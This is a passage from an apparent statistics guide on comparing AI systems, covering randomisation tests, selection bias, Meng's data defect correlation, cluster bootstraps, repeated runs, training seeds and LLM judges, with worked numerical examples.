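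Zhang and Zhao show the difference on a Melbourne trial that tested whether withdrawing weekend services from six hospital wards, one at a time in random order, lengthened patients' stays. For the simple difference in average stay, the randomisation test, which permutes the order of the wards, gave a p-value of 0.083, with 720 possible orders. Permuting the patients' wards or months of admission instead gave p-values below 0.0001. But the trial had not randomised these, and the wards had different specialties, so patients in different wards were not interchangeable. After an adjustment for differences between wards, the randomisation test gave 0.004, which is evidence of a longer stay, but weaker evidence than the unadjusted p-values below 0.0001 suggested.

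The same problem can arise with AI systems. Suppose a tester collects A's answers in the morning and B's in the evening, when an overloaded server cuts long answers short. The scores could then differ systematically even if the systems were identical, and a small p-value would not show whether the system or the server caused the difference. Sending all 400 requests in random order would guard against this.

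Medical statisticians have long argued over how much random sampling to assume. *Optimal Rerandomization via a Criterion that Provides Insurance Against Failed Experiments* (2019) points out that most experiments recruit subjects from nonrandom sources, and quotes the biostatistician John Lachin, who in 1988 called the population model for clinical trials "a matter of faith". *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024), on a method for analysing clinical trials, calls independent sampling from a larger population a "strong and unverifiable" assumption. Trials can do without this assumption because random assignment still supports a conclusion about the patients who took part. Benchmark comparisons usually have neither random sampling nor random assignment. Benchmark developers collect questions from exams, websites or paid writers, then filter them for difficulty and quality.

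| Study | Random sampling | Random assignment | What chance alone can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll of randomly chosen voters | Yes | No | A claim about all voters |
| Clinical trial with volunteers | No | Yes | A claim about the drug's effect on these volunteers |
| Two systems on questions drawn at random from a log of user questions | Yes | No | A claim about all questions in the log |
| Two systems on a typical published benchmark | No | No | If answers vary between runs, a claim about the benchmark's own questions |

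### Sampling error and selection bias

Without a random draw from the population of interest, the observed gap can be wrong for two separate reasons. Write *D* for the gap observed on the test set and *U* for the gap in use, over all the inputs that the claim covers. Between them stands *S*, the gap that the tester would find with an unlimited supply of questions from the same source, collected and filtered in the same way. Adding and subtracting *S* gives

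*D* − *U* = (*D* − *S*) + (*S* − *U*)

The difference *D* − *S* is the *sampling error*. It arises because the test set contains only some of the questions the source could supply, and its standard error is proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of questions. The difference *S* − *U* is the *selection bias*, which depends on how the source differs from actual use and not on *n*.

Both tests use only the results on the test set, so they measure only sampling error and cannot detect a difference between *S* and *U*. Assuming that the sample is representative means assuming that *S* equals *U*.

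Suppose 150 of the 200 questions in the running example are of type 1, perhaps arithmetic, and 50 are of type 2, perhaps questions about a contract. A does better on type 1 and B on type 2.

| | Questions | Only A right | Only B right | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 150 | 18 | 3 | +10 points |
| Type 2 | 50 | 2 | 7 | −10 points |
| **Test set** | 200 | 20 | 10 | +5 points |

Suppose also that 40% of the questions in use are of type 1 and 60% are of type 2. If the leads within each type are the same in use, A's overall lead there is

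0.40 × 10 − 0.60 × 10 = −2 points

so B is the better system for these users. The test set and the users would agree perfectly about which system is better at arithmetic and which at contracts, but they mix the two types in different proportions.

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the leads in the table are the true ones and that the source supplies three questions of type 1 for every question of type 2. Then *S* is +5, the sampling error happens to be zero, and the selection bias is 5 − (−2) = 7 points. With two types, the bias always equals the error in the share of type 1 multiplied by the difference between the two leads:

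(0.75 − 0.40) × (10 − (−10)) = 7 points

Collecting more questions from the same source, for example ten times as many in the same proportions, makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

| | 200 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Only A right / only B right | 20 / 10 | 200 / 100 |
| Observed lead for A | 5 points | 5 points |
| Exact two-sided p-value | 0.099 | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.3 to +10.3 | +3.3 to +6.7 |
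| A's true lead in use | −2 points | −2 points |

Neither interval contains the gap between the two systems in actual use. With 200 questions, the result isn't significant, so the tester may at least hesitate. With 2,000, the tester has overwhelming evidence that A is better on questions from this source, and may install the wrong system because of it.

The *mean squared error*, the average squared distance between the observed gap and the gap in use, combines the two kinds of error. It equals the squared standard error plus the squared bias. For 200 questions, it is 2.7² + 7², and its square root is about 7.5 points. For 2,000 questions, the square root is 7.1 points, so using ten times as many questions reduces the typical error by less than half a point.

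Switching to the randomisation test would not help. If half the questions in use were of each type, the leads of +10 and −10 would cancel out and the systems would be equally good for the users. Any significant result would then be a false positive as a claim about the population. But A would still lead by 5 points on the source, so a paired bootstrap or randomisation test at the 0.05 threshold would come out significant on roughly four in ten test sets of 200 questions and on practically all test sets of 2,000. With either test, the result would be statistically correct about the source, because A really is better on its questions.

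### Meng's identity for samples that are not random

Survey researchers face the same problem when the people who answer a poll differ from those who don't. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula for the total error that applies to any sample, random or not. To apply it here, suppose that users asked one million questions last month, 400,000 of type 1 and 600,000 of type 2, and that the 200 test questions are among them.

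Give every one of the million questions two numbers. *G* is A's result minus B's on that question (+1, 0 or −1). *R* is 1 if the question is in the test set and 0 if it is not. The average of *R* is then the sampled fraction *f*, here 200 out of 1,000,000, or 0.0002. The gap on the test set is the average of *R* × *G* divided by the average of *R*. Subtracting the gap over the whole million leaves

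error = cov(*R*, *G*) / *f*

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of a 0-or-1 variable with average *f* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)), so

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of *G*, and *ρ* is the correlation between being in the test set and favouring A. Meng calls *ρ* the *data defect correlation*. It measures data quality, the middle term measures data quantity, and *σ* measures how hard the problem is. The formula involves no probability assumptions, since it only rearranges the definition of the error. It does require correct recorded values, which for a benchmark means a correct answer key.

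In the example, *σ* is 0.404 and the middle term is 70.7, so a *ρ* of only 0.0024 produces an error of 7 points. In a simple random draw from a million questions, *ρ* varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.001. No one could notice a correlation of 0.0024 by looking through the questions, but it is enough to reverse the ranking of the two systems.

Meng also converts the error into an *effective sample size*, the size of a random sample that would have the same mean squared error. It is roughly

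*n*_eff = *f* / ((1 − *f*) × *ρ*²)

The 200 chosen test questions have a 7-point error, which gives them an effective size of 33. They are therefore about as informative about the gap in use as 33 random questions. The larger test has 2,000 questions but the same 7-point error, so its effective size is also 33.

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between responding and reporting a vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. At that correlation, an estimate from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would have the same mean squared error as one from a random sample of about 400. The larger a state's voting population, the further its actual Trump share tended to fall outside the survey's 95% interval. Meng uses the term "Big Data Paradox" for this pattern, in which more data makes us surer of a wrong answer.

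*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the identity to polling for the 2024 election and derives how the overconfidence grows. If the sampled fraction and the correlation stay constant, the distance between the estimate and the truth, in standard errors, increases with √*n*. The running example follows this rule, since the gap in use is 2.6 standard errors from the observed gap with 200 questions and 8.2 with 2,000.

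An analyst can improve data quality and can also collect more data, so *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of methods for such samples, goes too far when it describes quality as the only one of the three factors that an analyst can control. Meng lists both remedies but treats collecting more data as far less effective. It is particularly weak for benchmarks, because their few hundred or few thousand questions are a negligible fraction of the inputs that a widely used system receives.

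### What "representative" can mean

Benchmark authors often call their questions representative without saying in what sense. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller surveyed uses of the word in 1979, and *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) summarises the meanings they found. The word may simply praise the data, or it may refer to a sampling method that the author specifies later. It may also mean that no selective forces shaped the sample, that the sample is a miniature of the population, that the sample's members are typical, or that the sample covers every part of the population.

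Not all of these meanings justify a claim about the population. The 200 test questions cover both types, and each question may be typical of its type, but the ranking is still wrong for the users. A sample without selective forces, such as a random draw, would give the right ranking apart from sampling error. A miniature would too if it matched the population's proportions on every feature that affects the gap, but the tester would have to know those features. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* found two further uses in the AI literature. Some authors call synthetic data representative because they made it to resemble a target population, and others are vague about representativeness or don't mention it.

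*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) compares "representative" with words such as "fair" and "biased", which are useful because they capture an intuition but risky because they have several meanings. A benchmark author may use "representative" to mean that the benchmark has good coverage, while a reader who sees a p-value may take it to mean that the test items were drawn at random.

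A sample can also be representative for one quantity and not for another, as *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) notes. Suppose a third system, C, is 5 points ahead of B on both types of question. Its lead is then 5 points in any mixture of the two, so the 200 questions give an unbiased estimate of it. But if both systems score lower on type 2, the same questions overstate their accuracy in use. A paired comparison may therefore be sound even when both scores are biased, provided the lead does not depend on the type of question.

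*Sampling in Software Engineering Research* adds that random selection does not guarantee a representative sample, since a small sample may differ greatly from the population by chance. A p-value or confidence interval accounts for this risk. The paper also cautions that no sample size can overcome a bias in the *sampling frame*, the list from which the researcher draws. A random sample from a benchmark of 10,000 questions can represent the benchmark, but it inherits any bias in the benchmark.

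### Choosing the target of the claim

Recent work on LLM evaluation recommends that testers state what they are estimating before they compute uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind the NIST summary, gives estimates of both benchmark accuracy (on a fixed set of questions) and generalized accuracy (on all similar questions) for 22 LLMs on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider because they also include uncertainty from the selection of questions. NIST notes that two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

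The ordinary standard error is valid for generalized accuracy, but it makes the intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide, for the same reason that shuffling overstates the noise on fixed questions. Keller and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required further assumptions about how scores arise.

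The statistical model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about data tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, they were more consistent across repeated runs of the same question, but their success varied more between questions. A fixed-benchmark claim is therefore more certain for the table task than for the fallacy task. A population claim about the table task gains less from repeated runs, because most of the uncertainty comes from which questions the benchmark contains.

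Miller recommends the population view for LLM evaluations generally. He supposes that the questions are drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population, and he aims to measure the model's underlying skill rather than its score on particular questions. In his example, the model's probability of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the benchmark's questions. The variance of one right-or-wrong score is then 1/4, of which 1/6 comes from run-to-run variation and 1/12 from differences between questions. The uncertainty in a claim about the population includes both parts, while a claim about the fixed benchmark only has to account for the run-to-run part, which repeated runs can shrink towards zero.

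Miller's super-population is only a description of questions like the ones in the test, and nobody drew the questions from it. The assumption that the benchmark represents this population therefore can't be checked, but it holds almost by definition if the population consists of whatever resembles the benchmark. Miller's intervals and the generalized accuracy of Keller and colleagues both concern *S*, the gap at the source, not *U*, the gap in use. In the running example, A is 5 points better in generalized accuracy but 2 points worse for the users. Conclusions about users require either a further argument that *S* and *U* are close or separate evidence about the inputs in use.

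Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, defends the opposite choice for some evaluations. The paper constructs intervals for a model that has answered every problem many times. Ye argues that the fixed benchmark is the right target when the benchmark itself is of interest, as when reporting a score on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, or checking a fixed collection of documents. Repeating such an evaluation would use the same problems, so differences between them are not noise. The wider population is the right target when the problems stand in for a class of tasks. Ye says this applies to most questions about whether a training method makes models better reasoners.

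Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the other half. Its score is 50% on every run, so a fixed-benchmark interval should have zero width. The formula for random draws instead gives each problem's score a variance of 1/4, the largest possible. Ye also cites Zhou and colleagues (2026), who pooled all the answers from repeated runs of coding problems and computed an ordinary interval. It was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide for new ones. It was too narrow for new problems because repeated answers to one problem do not add new problems.

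Ye's examples place a comparison of two models on the same problems under the fixed target, but a tester running that comparison may want to make either claim. Competition organisers need the fixed-benchmark claim, while a company choosing a model for its customers needs the population claim.

Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, examined studies that use LLMs to screen abstracts for literature reviews, and objected that many published intervals have no population to refer to. If the researchers already know the correct decision on every abstract and the LLM has classified them all, the data are the complete population. They argue that sampling error is then "meaningless" and the standard error of any score is zero. Anyone who reports an interval has to state which population it describes.

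Meng's identity leads to the same conclusion. When the sample is the whole population, *f* is 1, so the middle term and the error are both zero, whatever the correlation. The objection therefore holds for claims about that review, but not for claims about the next one, and Madeyski and colleagues accept that intervals are useful for comparing LLMs across several reviews. Uncertainty also remains if the LLM might classify the same abstracts differently on another run, and they recommend repeated runs in that case.

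They also describe a case where a claim about the population is well founded. Researchers starting a new review can test the LLM on a random sample of the abstracts to decide whether it should screen the rest. The population is the full list of abstracts, and the random draw makes the sample representative of it. Madeyski and colleagues still advise against the bootstrap here, because a set of abstracts is unlikely to consist of independent and identically distributed items. This reason is fairly weak, since the random draw gives every abstract the same chance of selection, however much the abstracts differ. A better reason is that the bootstrap treats the list as infinite. If the sample covers half the list, the true standard error is √(1 − 0.5), or about 71%, of the bootstrap estimate.

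## Choosing what to resample: items, clusters, answers and training runs

The paired bootstrap draws the 200 questions one at a time, and the approximate randomisation test decides at random, separately for each question, whether to swap the two models' scores. Both procedures treat the questions as independent. Test questions often come in groups, such as ten questions about one contract, and then the tester may have to draw or swap whole groups. The choice of unit also determines which kind of variation the result measures. Resampling questions estimates how the gap would vary with new questions, and resampling documents estimates how it would vary with new documents. Resampling a model's answers estimates only how the gap would vary if the same model answered the same questions again.

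Koehn showed the effect of grouping by cutting the 30,000 test sentences into 100 blocks of 300 consecutive sentences and scoring the Spanish-to-English system on each block. BLEU ranged from 21% to 37%. On the 100 test sets described earlier, which spread their 300 sentences across the corpus, BLEU ranged only from 27% to 31%. In running text, the topic, style and original language usually stay the same over many sentences, so a whole block tends to be easy or hard to translate.

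A bootstrap on a single block cannot measure this variation, because it resamples only that block's 300 sentences. On two of the spread-out test sets, Koehn's bootstrap intervals were 4.2 and 5.5 points wide. An interval that wide around one block's score would be much too narrow for a system whose score differs by up to 16 points between blocks.

### The design effect

Suppose that the 200 questions in the running example are about 20 documents, with ten questions on each. A group of items that tend to give similar results is a *cluster*. Let σ² be the variance of the difference between A's and B's results on one question, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the differences on two questions about the same document. The sum of *m* differences from one document then has the variance

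*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρ*σ² = *m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

because each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of questions adds a covariance of *ρ*σ². With independent questions the variance would be *m*σ² alone. Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the *design effect*.

With ten questions per document and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The standard error is multiplied by √2.8, which raises it from 2.7 to about 4.5 points and widens the 95% interval from [−0.3, +10.3] to [−3.9, +13.9] points. The 200 questions give about as much precision as 200/2.8 ≈ 71 independent ones.

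Writing more questions about the same documents reduces the standard error very little. With 100 questions on each of the 20 documents, or 2,000 in total, the standard error is 3.9 points. Spreading the same 2,000 questions over 200 documents, with 10 on each, lowers it to 1.4 points.

Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. If the scores of two sentences in the same 300-sentence block had a correlation of 0.05, the design effect would be about 16, and block scores would have about four times the standard deviation of scores on 300 independent sentences. Koehn's two ranges, 16 points and 4 points, also differ by a factor of four.

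In a comparison of two systems, the correlation that matters is between score differences, not between the scores themselves. A document that is equally hard for both systems lowers both scores without changing the difference, so pairing removes some of the correlation. Some remains if one system tends to win on several questions about the same document, perhaps because it reads contracts better. If the claim is only about a fixed benchmark, the documents do not vary, so this correlation adds no uncertainty, provided that each answer is independent of the others.

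### Drawing and swapping whole clusters

The *cluster bootstrap*, also called the block bootstrap, keeps the questions about each document together.

1. Group the items by cluster, here the 20 documents.
2. Draw 20 documents at random with replacement. For each one, take all its questions with both systems' results.
3. Compute both systems' scores on the questions drawn, and store the difference.
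4. Repeat thousands of times, and read off the interval as in the ordinary paired bootstrap.

A document drawn twice contributes all its questions twice. The tester does not need to know how correlated a document's questions are, because the resamples preserve that correlation. If documents have different numbers of questions, the resamples will differ in size, which the metric's usual formula accounts for.

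Suppose A's lead varies between documents but adds up to ten questions, with the disagreements still split 20 to 10.

| A's lead on a document, in questions | +5 | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of documents | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The correlation in these data is about 0.2, and the cluster bootstrap gives a standard error of 4.6 points, in line with the design effect.

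For the randomisation test, the tester tosses one coin per document. On heads, A and B swap their results on all ten questions, and on tails they keep them. Swapping makes no difference on the seven documents with a lead of 0, which leaves 2¹³ = 8,192 patterns for the other 13. In 2,876 of them one system leads by ten questions or more, so the p-value is 0.35. Swapping single questions gave 0.099, because it treats a lead such as +5 on one document as five unrelated disagreements, and the shuffled totals then vary less than they should.

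The randomisation test's false-positive guarantee now requires A's and B's sets of ten results for each document to be exchangeable as wholes, and the documents to be independent of one another. Results within a document may depend on each other in any way.

Both methods work poorly when there are few clusters. The cluster bootstrap estimates the variation between documents from only 20 documents, so its intervals are too narrow, as they are for 20 independent items. The calculation that explained the bootstrap's extra false positives on 50 search topics gives a false-positive rate of about 7% with 20 clusters, 10% with 10 and 15% with 5, if the clusters' leads are roughly normal. A safer method is to treat the 20 document leads as the data and use the t-distribution, which gives an interval of −4.8 to +14.8 points here.

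Econometricians have measured similar errors in regressions on clustered data. In one simulation in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023), with 12 to 84 clusters of about 400 observations each, the bootstrap methods' rejection rates for true null hypotheses were always too high. In simulations for *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019), tests using the usual clustered standard errors rejected a true null hypothesis 7% to 14% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. That paper recommends flipping the sign of whole clusters when the observations within a cluster are not exchangeable. For an average score, this is the same as swapping labels by document.

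Swapping by cluster errs on the side of caution. Five clusters allow only 32 patterns, so the test can never reject at the 0.05 threshold, just as with five disagreements between single questions. With so few patterns, there is no reason to sample them instead of listing them all. For a closely related bootstrap, *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) recommends listing every pattern whenever there are fewer patterns than planned resamples.

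### Clusters in published benchmarks

Miller compared ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column gives the correlation that would produce each ratio if all clusters in a benchmark were the same size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Implied correlation |
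|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.1 |

Ignoring the passages on DROP would give an interval less than a third as wide as it should be. Mandujano Reyes found smaller ratios in simulations with 250 clusters, where the clustered error rose from 1.4 to 1.6 to 2.1 times the ordinary error as the correlation and cluster size increased. All these figures are for one model's score. The ratio for a difference between two models may be smaller, because pairing removes difficulty that the models share. Miller's formula for that case adds up the differences within each cluster, then squares each sum. On the 20 documents above, it gives the same 4.6 points as the cluster bootstrap.

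In *On the Statistical Significance Testing for Natural Language Processing*, Zhu (2020) proposed the cluster bootstrap for test sets in which several sentences come from the same article. Clusters can also arise from the way testers build a benchmark, even when its items share no text.

*PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) ranks LLMs by the speed, memory use and energy consumption of the correct programs they write. It tests 13 models on the same programming problems in seven languages. A model that finds a fast algorithm in Python will probably find it in Java too, so the bootstrap resamples whole problems and keeps all seven languages together. One of the two problem sets has 99 problems. The other has only 10, so its 70 combinations of problem and language amount to 10 independent units, and Rua and colleagues warn that their tests have little power on the smaller set.

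*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures whether further training has changed a model's behaviour, such as its willingness to accept being shut down. Two of the question sets contain 30 questions in six paraphrases each, which gives 180 answers, but Kaplan resamples the 30 questions.

Groups may also be nested inside larger groups. If the 20 documents in the running example were contracts from four companies, and contracts from the same company resembled each other, the company would be the right unit for a claim about other companies' contracts. Four companies are too few for either test, and no resampling scheme can fix that.

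### Resampling systems, documents or both

When a study draws conclusions about systems in general, the systems it tests are also a sample. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, studied automatic metrics for scoring document summaries. A good metric gives scores that correlate well with human ratings, and researchers estimate that correlation from a table with one row per summarisation system and one column per input document. A bootstrap can resample the rows, the columns or both.

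Deutsch and colleagues compared the three schemes by randomly splitting the systems and documents of three data sets into halves. They computed a 95% interval for one metric's correlation from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. They repeated this 1,000 times for each scheme.

| Redrawn | Held fixed | What the interval covers | Intervals containing the other half's correlation |
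|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Documents | Similar systems on these documents | 72–81% |
| Documents | Systems | These systems on similar documents | 58–73% |
| Both | Neither | Similar systems on similar documents | 82–98% |

Deutsch and colleagues conclude that redrawing both systems and documents works best, because the share of its intervals that contain the other half's correlation is closest to 95%. But 95% is the wrong target, because the correlation in the other half has sampling error of its own. If the errors in the two halves are normal and equally large, a perfect 95% interval would contain that correlation only about 83% of the time. By that standard, redrawing both gives intervals that are about right in one case and too wide in most others. Redrawing only the systems or only the documents still gives intervals that are too narrow.

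Deutsch and colleagues also propose three ways to swap scores when testing which of two metrics agrees better with human ratings. The first tosses a coin for each system to decide whether to swap the two metrics' scores on all its summaries. The second does the same for each document and all summaries of it. The third tosses a coin for each summary, and they expect its conclusions to hold for both new systems and new documents.

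That expectation is doubtful. One of their data sets has 16 systems and 100 documents, so flipping a separate coin for each summary treats 1,600 summaries as independent. A metric that overrates one system on every document would break that assumption, just as a document on which A wins five questions does in the running example. Deutsch and colleagues found that swapping single summaries detected real differences most often, but their simulation contained only real differences, so it could not show how often the method finds a difference that does not exist.

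In most comparisons of two systems, the tester can hold the systems fixed and resample the questions or documents. For example, a company choosing between A and B has no interest in other systems. To claim that one way of building systems beats another, the tester needs several systems built each way.

### Several answers to each question

Because an LLM's answers vary from run to run, testers often run every question several times. Wang separates two sources of chance in the score difference. *Data noise* comes from the choice of questions, and *prediction noise* from the choice of answers. For *n* independent questions with *K* answers from each system,

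variance of the score difference = (*V*_data + *V*_pred / *K*) / *n*

Here *V*_data is the variance between questions in A's long-run average lead, and *V*_pred is the variance that differences between repeated answers add on a typical question. Sampling more answers per question reduces only the contribution from *V*_pred, while adding questions reduces both contributions.

The running example has only one run, which gives a total variance of 0.1475 per question but can't separate prediction noise from data noise. Suppose repeated runs showed that 0.10 of the variance was prediction noise and 0.0475 was data noise. If the questions are independent, the standard errors are as follows.

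| Design | Answers per system | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, 1 answer each | 200 | 2.7 points |
| 200 questions, 5 answers each | 1,000 | 1.8 points |
| 200 questions, unlimited answers | – | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 questions, 1 answer each | 1,000 | 1.2 points |

For the same number of answers, new questions are always at least as good as repeated ones. The case for repeating rests on cost, since a good new question may take an expert hours to write. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the best number of answers for a fixed budget,

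*K** = √((*V*_pred / *V*_data) × (cost of a question / cost of an answer))

If a new question costs 20 times as much as one answer from each system, the best number of answers per question from each system here is √(2.1 × 20), or about 6.5.

Estimates of how much repetition helps differ widely. Zhou and colleagues ran each of 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval around the score by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. On average, the models solved about 80% of problems either every time or never, so repetition could remove little noise. Wang found much larger gains. In the earlier HumanEval example, averaging over many answers lowers the smallest gap that a paired test can detect from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

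Zhou and colleagues report the uncertainty of one model's score, which includes all the variation in difficulty between problems, whereas Wang compares pairs of models on the same questions, so the shared difficulty cancels and prediction noise makes up more of the remaining uncertainty. The *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, also matters. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.3. Wang found that prediction noise exceeded data noise on the benchmark CRUXEval at a temperature of 0.8 but not at 0.2. Miller points out that lowering the temperature to gain precision can turn prediction noise into data noise and can also change the model's average score.

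Repeated answers to one question form a cluster, so the intervals that Zhou and colleagues computed from pooled answers were too narrow for drawing conclusions about new problems. The median correlation between two runs on the same problem was 0.74, so with five runs the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.74, or about 4. With intervals that allowed for this, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

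A *two-level bootstrap* imitates both sources of chance.

1. Draw *n* questions with replacement, and use the same questions for both systems.
2. For each question drawn, and for each system separately, draw *K* answers with replacement from that system's *K* answers to it.
3. Average the answers, compute the score difference and store it.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the stored differences.

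A *one-level bootstrap* resamples questions but not answers, so each question keeps its average score. It already includes prediction noise, because averages of *K* answers vary more between questions than long-run averages would. Resampling the answers as well therefore counts part of that noise twice, which adds (*K* − 1)/*K* × *V*_pred/*K* to the variance per question.

Zhou and colleagues found that the double counting widened their intervals by only 0.3% to 4.8%. In simulations, two-level intervals contained the true value 94.9% to 95.6% of the time and one-level intervals 93.5% to 94.8%, so either method would be adequate. The extra width can be larger in paired comparisons. With the variances assumed for the running example and five answers per question, the two-level interval would be 11% too wide, and the one-level bootstrap is simpler and more accurate.

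Resampling only the answers, with the questions held fixed, gives an interval for a claim about that particular benchmark. With *K* answers per question, the interval's width is √((*K* − 1)/*K*) times what it should be, so it is 11% too narrow with five answers and 29% too narrow with two. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by using a formula that divides by *K* − 1. Computing such an interval requires at least two answers per question, which they consider a better reason for repeating runs than the modest gain in precision.

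Several published benchmarks report intervals that reflect only the variation between repeated runs. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests software agents on 89 tasks. The published intervals hold the tasks fixed and separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing's intervals, which also account for the choice of tasks and for differences between the programs that connect a model to its tools, separate none of them.

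### Training runs

Training also involves chance, because the order of the examples and the random starting values affect the result. Training the same system twice therefore produces two different systems. If A is a new training method and B an old one, comparing a single trained copy of each may not show which method is better, because either copy may score unusually high or low by chance.

Machine translation researchers faced this problem before LLMs existed. Clark, Dyer and colleagues (2011), in *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation*, studied the last stage of building a translation system, in which a partly random search sets the weights of the system's components. They repeated the search 300 times for each of two Chinese-to-English systems and 50 times for each of two German-to-English systems. On average, the newer system scored 1.5 BLEU points higher for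 Chinese and 0.2 higher for German. They then ran the approximate randomisation test on single runs.

| Runs compared | Chinese to English, p-value | German to English, p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Good run of the old system, poor run of the new | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Median run of each | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Poor run of the old system, good run of the new | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

A researcher who made one run of each system could have reached almost any conclusion. Clark and colleagues then simulated researchers who made five runs of each. For the Chinese systems, 95% of the p-values lay between 0.001 and 0.034, but for the German ones they still ranged from 0.001 to 0.38. Clark and colleagues recommended at least three runs of each system.

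Their test included the output of all the runs but still shuffled it sentence by sentence. A run with good weights tends to do well on many sentences, so its luck can look like a consistent advantage. For a claim about the two methods, each training run is a cluster that contains every test item, so a larger test set doesn't reduce the variation between runs. If retraining changed each system's score with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, it would add a standard deviation of about 2.1 points to the gap between one run of A and one of B. Combined with the 2.7 points from the choice of questions, this gives a standard error of about 3.4 points.

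A test that treats runs as units shuffles whole runs between the two methods. With three runs of each method, there are 20 ways to divide the six runs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. With four runs of each, there are 70 ways and the smallest p-value is about 0.03. With five, there are 252 ways and it is about 0.008. Three runs of each method can give a rough idea of the spread, but they are too few for this test to give a significant result at the 0.05 level.

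Wang compared pairs of language models that differed only in their training *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in training. If seeds added no more variation than the item-level test allows for, 5% of these pairs would differ significantly at the 0.05 threshold. More than 5% did on the benchmark NQ, and fewer did on HellaSwag. Measuring the variation between seeds and running a significance test therefore can't reliably replace each other. Wang also explains that formulas for prediction noise fail here because they assume that chance acts separately on each question, as it does when a model samples its answers, whereas one training seed affects all the answers together.

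Retraining a large model several times is usually too expensive. A developer with one trained copy of each system can still compare those two copies, and a customer choosing between finished products needs only that comparison.

### AI judges

Many tests have no answer key, so testers ask another LLM to judge the answers. The score then depends on which model judges and on the wording of its instructions. Messing calculated how much this dependence adds to the score's uncertainty in two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology. Standard errors that ignored the added uncertainty were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

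For the safety application, three judge models rated 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful requests. Differences between the judges' average ratings made up 43.8% of the variance of the mean score, and disagreements about particular responses another 16.7%. The variance can be written roughly as

*V*_items / *n* + *V*_judges / *M* + *V*_items×judges / (*n* × *M*)

where *M* is the number of judges and the last term covers disagreements about particular items. With one judge, more items leave the middle term untouched. The interval shrinks around that judge's average rating, which may be far from the average of other reasonable judges.

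Messing showed the consequence with 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Three judges rated every pair under five versions of the instructions, and Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations as the true value. The ordinary 95% interval from one judge and one version had reasonable coverage in samples of 100 pairs, but in samples of 2,000 it contained the true value only 78% of the time.

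Adding judges was the most efficient way to reduce the standard error in the safety application. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions, instead of one of each, cut the projected standard error by 49% and took nine times as many model calls. Increasing to five versions and eight repetitions of each rating would take 120 times the original number of calls and cut the error by only another 5%.

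These figures describe average ratings and probably overstate the problem for a comparison of two systems. A judge's strictness cancels in the score difference if it applies equally to A and B, but a preference for one system, perhaps because it writes longer answers, does not. Messing's variance model leaves out such preferences, so it can't be used to estimate their size. Kaplan compared versions of the same model before and after further training and found that most of the noise came from variation in the model's own answers, and that more questions would improve precision more than a better judge.

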